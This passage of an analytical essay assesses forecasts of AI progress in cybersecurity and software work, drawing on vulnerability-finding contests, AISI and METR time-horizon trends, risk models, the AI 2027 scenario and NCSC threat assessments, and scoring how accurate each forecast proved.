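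Official statistics don't solve the problem, because they count only reported vulnerabilities. The security company Rapid7 notes that submissions to the CVE catalogue grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year, before AI had much effect. In April 2026, NIST acknowledged that its vulnerability database could no longer keep up and began to prioritise entries by risk. If a forecaster divides AI's findings by the number of published entries, the result therefore depends partly on how fast the catalogues process submissions.

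Contest organisers can plant the flaws themselves so that they know the total. In the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the best systems found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 25% in 2024. A year later, the figures were 86% and 68%, according to Aggarwal and Singh. The odds of finding a flaw rose about tenfold and the odds of patching it about sixfold. These gains reflect better engineering by the competing teams as well as better models.

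The second contest also allows a small comparison of planted and real flaws. The systems patched about 79% of the planted flaws they found. They also found 18 real flaws and, according to Reworr and colleagues, patched 11 of them (61%). With only 18 cases, the difference could be due to chance, but we would expect a difference in this direction if real flaws are harder to fix.

### Checking and fixing

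AI has sped up finding flaws more than checking and fixing them. Anthropic had three researchers check the first bug that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox. By the time they had confirmed and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one, which moved much of the checking to Mozilla.

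Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, about 90 of which didn't concern security, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Many of these were still real bugs, but someone had to separate them from the 22 security flaws. Counting reports instead of confirmed vulnerabilities would have made AI's contribution look about five times as large.

AI can take over some of the checking. Mozilla's system requires the model to produce a test case that triggers each bug it reports, and the system had produced fewer than 15 false alarms by May, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026). This works especially well for errors in how a program uses memory, because a standard tool detects them automatically. Flaws in a program's rules about who may see what have no equally simple test, so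 their rate of false alarms may not be as low.

Fixing vulnerabilities is harder to speed up than finding them. HackerOne's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* describes a growing gap between how fast people report valid vulnerabilities and how fast organisations fix them. Leidwinger writes in *Ask Us Anything* that reports on HackerOne's platform rose 92% in a year and that fixing times across the industry got longer. HackerOne sells help with this problem, so it has a reason to stress it. But Melissa Hathaway, a cyber policy specialist with no such product to sell, also argues that AI is changing the balance between discovery and repair, in an article that Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises.

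AI's share of the work can rise while people's workload also grows. Suppose each flaw takes an expert ten hours, four to find it and six to check it, fix it and ship the repair. If AI does all of the finding, it does 40% of the work on each flaw, measured in expert hours. But if it also finds three times as many flaws, people spend 18 hours for every ten they spent before, an increase of 80%.

Rules about who gets credit can also change the share. Under its 2026 bug-bounty policy, Mozilla gives its own automated tools seven days to find a new flaw before outside researchers can claim a reward for it. Mozilla introduced the rule because duplicate reports had increased and outsiders sometimes found flaws before its tools did. The rule will probably raise the share of bugs credited to AI even if the models don't improve.

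### From benchmark scores to real attacks

Quantitative risk models are meant to connect test results to harm without assuming that the two move together. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) develops nine such models, each for one type of attack. They estimate yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

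To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. They first estimate every factor for attackers who use little or no AI, based on past incidents and intelligence reports. Experts then judge how each factor would change if AI reached a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies have paid people to find.

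Suppose an attack has four steps. Without AI, attackers succeed at them 50%, 60%, 80% and 50% of the time, so 12% of attempts succeed at all four. Now suppose AI raises the first two success rates to 70% and 75% and lets each attacker try twice as often.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 12% | 21% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
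| Expected damage per year | $12 million | $42 million |

The expected damage rises 3.5-fold, although the chance of success less than doubles. The table also shows that if AI can't improve the last step, at most half of all attempts will succeed, however well it does on the others.

The link between benchmark and attack comes from expert judgement, because there is too little data on real AI-assisted attacks to measure it. For one of the nine models, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the models' estimates are least certain for the abilities that a forecast has to cover. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used language models playing the part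 of experts, and one human expert checked their estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, AI available in 2025 already increased the expected damage, and AI that could solve every benchmark task would increase it further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Once Cybench and BountyBench saturate, the damage estimate stops changing, so such a model can't be used to forecast the effects of further AI progress.

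An alternative is to measure cost. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues that identifies the steps taking up at least 10% of an attack's total resources, then measures how much cheaper AI makes them. This is close to a share of expert hours, and it gives AI little credit for steps that were already cheap. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they apply to more kinds of risk. They also point out that a numerical model can be shown to be wrong. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, its makers know they have to revise it.

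### Google's share of AI-written code

Software development has a longer record of AI's share in real use. Google reported that AI wrote 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The two rises are equal in both percentage points and log-odds, since the odds tripled each time, from 1:3 to 1:1 to 3:1. The first rise took about a year and the second about six months.

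Another tripling would bring the share to 90% in about October 2026 at the faster pace, or April 2027 at the slower one. Three rounded figures aren't enough to tell which pace will last.

The series is weak evidence about security. Google sells AI coding tools, and the figures come from its own executives, not from an outside audit. The share could have risen because more engineers used the tools, because Google gave them better software, or because the models improved, and a security forecast needs to isolate the effect of better models. Google's engineers also review the code that AI writes, so AI can write 75% of the code without doing 75% of the labour.

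AI also increases the total amount of code written. If AI adds three times as much code as engineers write, its share is 75%, even if engineers write as much as before. Each extra line could contain a vulnerability, so this growth could increase the amount of security work left to do.

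## How accurate have earlier forecasts of this kind been?

Several forecasters overestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise in 2025, then underestimated how much models would improve at security work in 2026. Few security forecasts have both a definite prediction and a measured outcome, so some of the evidence comes from software engineering and mathematics.

### AISI's two doubling times

AISI's two estimates of how fast the time horizon doubles on its short security tasks, 8 months and then 4.7 months, each imply a forecast for spring 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Six months of growth would therefore take the best models to

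16 × 2^(6/8) ≈ 27 minutes at the November rate, or

16 × 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 39 minutes at the February rate.

AISI reported that the leading models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. It shows their horizons only on a chart, with very wide error bars, but we can roughly estimate how far off the trends were from the six longest tasks, all of which Mythos Preview solved on every attempt.

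If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon had been 39 minutes and the steepness b had been 1, it would have had a 24% chance of solving an eight-hour task and about a 1 in 5,000 chance of solving six of them in a row. For the chance of six in a row to reach even 5%, its 80% horizon would have to be about three hours, nearly five times the February forecast and seven times the November one.

This calculation treats the six tasks as independent and ignores any failures on shorter tasks, which would lower the horizon. Sonnet 4.5 is also a rough starting point, because a single model can be above or below the trend line. If the trend line was at 25 minutes when Sonnet 4.5 came out, the two forecasts would be 42 and 61 minutes, still far below three hours.

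Scoring these trends as forecasts is slightly unfair, because AISI calls its fitted curve an imperfect model and says it is "not a future prediction". The February estimate was also internal, and the two new models had already exceeded it by the time AISI published it. Until then, outsiders had the December trends report, in which AISI wrote that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Anyone who planned from that figure in the spring was using a doubling time that AISI had already cut by about 40%.

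### METR's seven-month trend

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that time horizons on METR's software tasks had doubled every 207 days since 2019, though they warned that growth might have sped up in 2024. We can check this trend by extending it from the 110-minute horizon of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, to three later models.

| Model | Months after o3 | Horizon predicted by the trend | METR's estimate |
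|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 2 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 hours 45 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 5 hours 5 minutes | about 12 hours |

The trend's prediction was slightly too high for GPT-5 and slightly too low for Opus 4.5, whose confidence interval easily includes the predicted value. For Opus 4.6, the prediction was too low by a factor of more than two. METR tested Opus 4.6 on a larger set of tasks, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. But even METR's lowest corrected estimate for that model, 7 hours 38 minutes, is well above the trend.

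AISI's analysis of METR's results also found faster growth than the long-run trend. AISI estimates that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if the data include Mythos Preview. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would grow 3.4-fold in a year. Doubling every 4.2 months, it grows 7.2-fold, so a forecaster who extended the long-run trend for a year would have predicted less than half the actual horizon.

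The outcomes used to score these forecasts can change too. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its horizons for recent models by up to 20%. On the 207-day trend, a 20% reduction equals about two months of progress. A forecast that had looked 10% too low could now be too high.

Some models may have no usable outcome to check a forecast against. METR published three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't regard them as robust. A forecast for mid-2026 could look too high or too low depending on which of the three a critic picked.

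### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Researchers have also tried to predict benchmark scores directly. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), Epoch AI's David Owen fitted curves to smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. His predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score across a large collection of tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. A forecast for one security task is therefore likely to be much less accurate than a forecast for a whole benchmark.

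*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six forecasting methods on 38 models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute, and others worked in two stages. The researchers chose a two-stage method that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. Elo ratings rank chatbots by how often people prefer their answers to those of other chatbots.

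"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" applied its method to three tests of AI agents, including Cybench. It predicted that the best agents would score 87% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. The paper said this forecast might be too low, because it ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

The fitted curve's forecast was too high. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%. It also cites a survey, AI 2025, whose respondents had predicted 88%, almost the same as the curve. One possible reason both forecasts were too high is that faulty tasks kept the highest achievable score below 100%.

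Forecasts can also be too low, and by much more. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June 2022. They expected 13% on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, but the best model reached 50%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Their forecasts for the other two were within four points, slightly too high for recognising altered images and slightly too low for classifying videos.

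### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might surpass humans by the end of 2027. Its many numerical predictions make it unusually easy to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 means progress went at the predicted pace and 0.5 means half that pace.

The scenario's overall grade in February 2026 was about 0.65, meaning that it had predicted faster progress than occurred. A preliminary analysis with more data raised the grade to about 0.75 by July. The averaging method affects the grade as much as the extra data does. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 0.58 to 0.66, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The authors consider the averages over individual predictions a worse guide.

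The scenario's largest errors were on particular benchmarks. It predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion.

METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from a 2025 forecasting model, so that trajectory was close to perfect. But the model's originally published graph contained an error and showed a steeper curve. Actual growth was only 0.66 times the pace of that curve, so people who relied on the graph got a forecast that was much too fast.

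The scenario's security predictions are in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), and are hard to score because of how Dean defined them. His Cybench forecast is for the best model inside an AI company, released or not. The model gets ten submissions per challenge, with feedback after each on whether the answer was correct, and may cost no more than a human would.

Dean expected internal models to score higher than public ones. If a public model passes his predicted score early, he underestimated the pace of progress. Public results can't show that he overestimated it, because an internal model may have reached the score on time even if no public model did.

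Dean's other measure is a "hacking horizon", the length of task that AI completes half the time, where length is how long a top professional team of five takes. AISI and Lyptus instead use the working time of individual experts. If five people could divide the work perfectly, a task that took the team one hour would take one expert five hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that fivefold difference equals about 11 months of progress. Real teams divide work less neatly, so the correct conversion factor is smaller, but comparing Dean's horizon with AISI's requires choosing one.

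One of Dean's predictions can be roughly checked. He expected Chinese models to stay about six months behind the best American ones until early 2027. In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for two Chinese open-weight models on security tests. AISI compared released models, whereas Dean meant the best models inside each country's companies, but his figure looks about right so far.

### Expectations without a formula

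AISI also made forecasts that didn't rely on a fitted trend. For example, Engadget reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, while Diario TI reports that it expected no public model to complete the range during 2026. A model released in December 2026 that solved the range the following month would contradict Engadget's version but not Diario TI's.

In this case the prediction failed either way, because GPT-6 Astra went on the market in September, before AISI reported that it had solved the range. The only possible quibble is that AISI switched off the safeguards that public users get.

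We can't tell how many months off AISI's forecast was. Someone who predicts that a test will remain unsolved through 2026 might expect a solution in early 2027 or in 2030. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said only that the institute had expected the range to hold for "a lot longer". We could measure the error only if AISI had published a probability for each year.

The configuration fault in Zero Energy also made the range easier than AISI intended. AISI missed the fault in its own review, Diario TI reports, and the NCSC found no complete route to the target in its review. Part of AISI's forecasting error therefore came from misjudging its own range, and testing the same models on a repaired version would show how much.

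AISI's repeated upward revisions during 2026, which CursDeGuvernare reported, are also a warning sign. A forecaster who takes in new evidence correctly should not be able to predict whether the next revision will be up or down. For example, a forecaster who gives a model a 20% chance of solving a test this year but expects to raise that to 40% next month should forecast 40% today.

Expert surveys show the same pattern on a longer scale. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. *AI 2027* has AI taking over all coding in 2027, but Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it, have moved their forecasts later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for that was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

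The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the best model's 80% horizon, as measured by METR, at the end of 2026. The median prediction was 3.4 hours. The best measured horizon had already reached 3.1 hours in May. At the recent growth rate in METR's measurements, the remaining 10% would take less than three weeks, so the panel's median was almost certainly too low. The size of the error may stay unknown, because METR has trouble measuring the newest models.

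### The NCSC's official assessments

The NCSC publishes assessments of how AI will change the threat to British organisations. In 2025, it warned that AI would make attacks more frequent, more effective and harder to detect by 2027, according to Data Centre & Network News' *AI set to supercharge cyber threats by 2027*.

Events since then fit this warning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But these examples don't show whether attacks have become more frequent, and the warning, as reported, gives no rate to compare them with. The "harder to detect" part of the warning is especially difficult to check, because undetected attacks don't appear in the statistics.

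The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* reports a more specific prediction by Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer. He expected AI to become very good at revealing how vulnerable software is, and organisations to lack the staff to sort through the results and respond. The surge in Firefox security fixes supports the first half, and the growing backlog that HackerOne describes supports the second. Whitehouse was right about the direction, but he gave no numbers or dates, so we can't tell whether he was right about the pace.

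In autumn 2026 the NCSC published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. In its annual report in November, the agency called it "highly likely" that ransomware involving AI-powered malware would hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

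This forecast can be scored, at least in principle. British intelligence assessments use a standard scale on which "highly likely" means 80 to 90%. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 85%, the middle of the "highly likely" range, would score 0.02 if the attack happened and 0.72 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

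The outcome of one forecast is very weak evidence of the NCSC's accuracy. If its "highly likely" forecasts are well calibrated, about 17 in 20 should come true, and checking that takes dozens of forecasts. Whoever scores this forecast will also have to decide whether "by 2028" includes 2028, and how much of the malware's work AI must do for it to count as AI-powered.

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That would include the NCSC's own 2025 assessment, which still had at least a year left in the period it covered.

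### The record

The table lists the two NCSC assessments and the forecasts that have a definite prediction. "Too slow" means that AI progressed faster than the forecast.

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Judgement | 13% on MATH by June 2022 | 50% | Too slow |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Judgement | 57% on MMLU by June 2022 | 68% | Too slow |
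| AI 2025 survey | Judgement | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted trend | 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 | 81% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Judgement | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, central trajectory | Model | Growth of METR's 80% horizon | 1.04 times the predicted pace | About right |
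| Dean, April 2025 | Judgement | China about 6 months behind until early 2027 | 4 to 7 months in July 2026 | About right so far |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted trend | 50% horizon of about 5 hours in February 2026 | About 12 hours | Too slow |
| AISI, November 2025 | Fitted trend | 80% horizon of 27 minutes in spring 2026 | Probably about 3 hours or more | Too slow |
| AISI, February 2026 | Fitted trend | 80% horizon of 39 minutes in spring 2026 | Probably about 3 hours or more | Too slow |
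| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Judgement | 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May | Almost certainly too slow |
| AISI on Zero Energy | Judgement | No model released in 2026 solves it | Two did | Too slow |
| NCSC, 2025 | Judgement | More frequent and effective attacks by 2027 | No agreed measure | Can't be scored |
| NCSC, November 2026 | Judgement | AI-powered ransomware hits critical infrastructure by 2028 | Not yet due | – |

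The three forecasts that overestimated the pace of progress all concern the same coding benchmark and have outcomes from 2025. The forecasts that mention security directly either underestimated the pace, were about right or could not be scored. Counting the table's rows as a tally would be misleading because they overlap heavily and their outcomes were measured with widely varying precision.

### Do fitted trends beat judgement?

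A fair comparison requires both methods to have predicted the same thing, as they did for SWE-bench Verified. They were about equally accurate there, with errors of 6 points for the fitted trend and 7 for the survey.

METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes in November 2025. Extrapolating 13 months ahead, to the end of 2026, gives the following forecasts.

| Method | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
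|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days | 1.7 hours |
| The panel's median | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 4.2 months | 3.8 hours |

The best models had reached 3.1 hours by May, so all three forecasts look too low. The panel did much better than the long-run trend and slightly worse than the recent one. The comparison is rough, since METR enlarged its test in the meantime and the panel may have seen results newer than Opus 4.5's.

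The choice between the two doubling times matters more here than the choice between a formula and a panel. The forecaster has to judge, without a formula, whether the faster growth since 2024 is the better guide to the next year. The model behind *AI 2027* had a central trajectory close to the pace METR later measured, so the judgement about growth built into it was more accurate than the 207-day trend would have been.

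Forecasters also have to judge what a given horizon means. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain why they no longer rely only on time horizons to predict when AI will take over coding. They say it is unclear which horizon, if any, would be long enough for that. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as models improve, and the answer changes the predictions enormously.

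They prefer instead to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They take the speed-up minus one, estimate how long that number takes to double, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they associate with full automation. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the number is 0.5. The next doubling would make them twice as fast, and the one after that three times as fast. A similar measure in security would compare how long testers take with and without AI, and would track the labour saved more closely than a time horizon does.

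A fitted trend is easy to check because it gives a number for every date. Anyone could see within months that AISI's 8-month doubling time was too long. AISI's expectation for Zero Energy was a yes-or-no statement without a probability, and the NCSC's 2025 warning was even vaguer. Forecasters can find and correct their errors sooner when a forecast is easy to check, though that doesn't make the forecast accurate.

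A trend across many tasks would not have predicted the jump from no completions to all of them on Zero Energy. Owen's results suggest that errors partly cancel out in an average over many tasks, but this doesn't help a forecast about a single range, whether it comes from a formula or an expert.

### How error grows with distance

An error in the growth rate compounds. Suppose a model succeeds at a 4-hour task 20% of the time and b is 1. A forecaster expects the horizon to double every 8 months, but it doubles every 4.7 months.

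| Months ahead | Actual horizon ÷ forecast horizon | Forecast success | Actual success | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 30% | 38% | 8 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 41% | 59% | 18 |
| 24 | 4.3 | 67% | 90% | 23 |
| 36 | 8.9 | 85% | 98% | 13 |

The error in the horizon keeps growing, but the error in the share of attempts that succeed peaks and then shrinks, because the forecast and actual shares both approach 100%. A forecast of the share can therefore look accurate in the long run despite being badly wrong about when the share would rise. The error in the date matters more to a planner who has to be ready when AI succeeds in 50% of attempts. In this example, AI reaches 50% after 9 months, but the forecaster expected it to take 16.

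*AI 2027* shows the same effect on dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would slip by 11 months to late 2027. An event at the end of 2027 would slip by about 18 months to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect further delays because they think the growth of computing and research staff will slow down.

A one-off jump would make forecasts too low by a constant factor. If Mythos Preview put security ability 7 months ahead of AISI's February trend and growth then returned to its old pace, the actual horizon would stay about 2.8 times as long as the forecast. If Mythos Preview was instead the start of faster growth, that ratio would keep rising.

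In METR's results after o3, the forecast error was larger further ahead. The 207-day trend missed by less than 30% at four and seven months, and by more than half at ten months. But three models are too few to establish a rule, and the third result came from a different version of the test.

None of the scored forecasts covers much more than a year. Forecasts that look two or more years ahead, such as Kwa and colleagues' estimate of when AI will reach a one-month horizon, can't be scored yet. The record therefore gives some idea of how wrong a six-month or one-year forecast can be, but almost no direct evidence about a three-year one.

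### Do memorable misses distort the record?

News reports tend to cover security tests that AI systems beat earlier than expected. When a cyber range lasts as long as its designers expected, journalists rarely report it, so outsiders rarely hear about the prediction. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions, of which half prove too slow and half too fast. If journalists report 40% of the slow predictions and 10% of the fast ones, readers see 20 that were too slow and 5 that were too fast, and would conclude that forecasters underestimate AI four times out of five.

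The Zero Energy prediction probably became public in this way, since the available reports of it date from after the models had solved the range. If AISI privately made similar predictions about other tests and got them right, those predictions are missing from the table. AISI's statement that progress exceeded its forecasts all year is stronger evidence of a real bias, because it covers more than one prediction.

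In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters were within four points on two of the four benchmarks but off by 37 points on MATH. People tend to remember the MATH result, which on its own makes the forecasters look much less accurate.

Counting misses also exaggerates the evidence when several have the same cause. AISI's two doubling times failed on the same two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and evidence against the panel's forecast appeared in the same few weeks. These are closer to one failure than three, because any forecast that did not anticipate the jump in April 2026 would have been too slow.

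The date of grading matters for the same reason. *AI 2027* looked considerably too fast in February 2026 and less so in July. If its authors had graded it only in February, it would have remained a clear overestimate of AI. The survey and the fitted trend for SWE-bench Verified were also graded before the April jump.

Backtests mostly avoid the bias toward memorable misses, because researchers score every prediction the method makes. The error in Ho and colleagues' backtest was much smaller than the security misses of 2026, but they were predicting general capability across many benchmarks, which is easier than predicting one kind of work. AISI could run the same kind of check on security by publishing its earlier internal forecasts, including the ones that were right.
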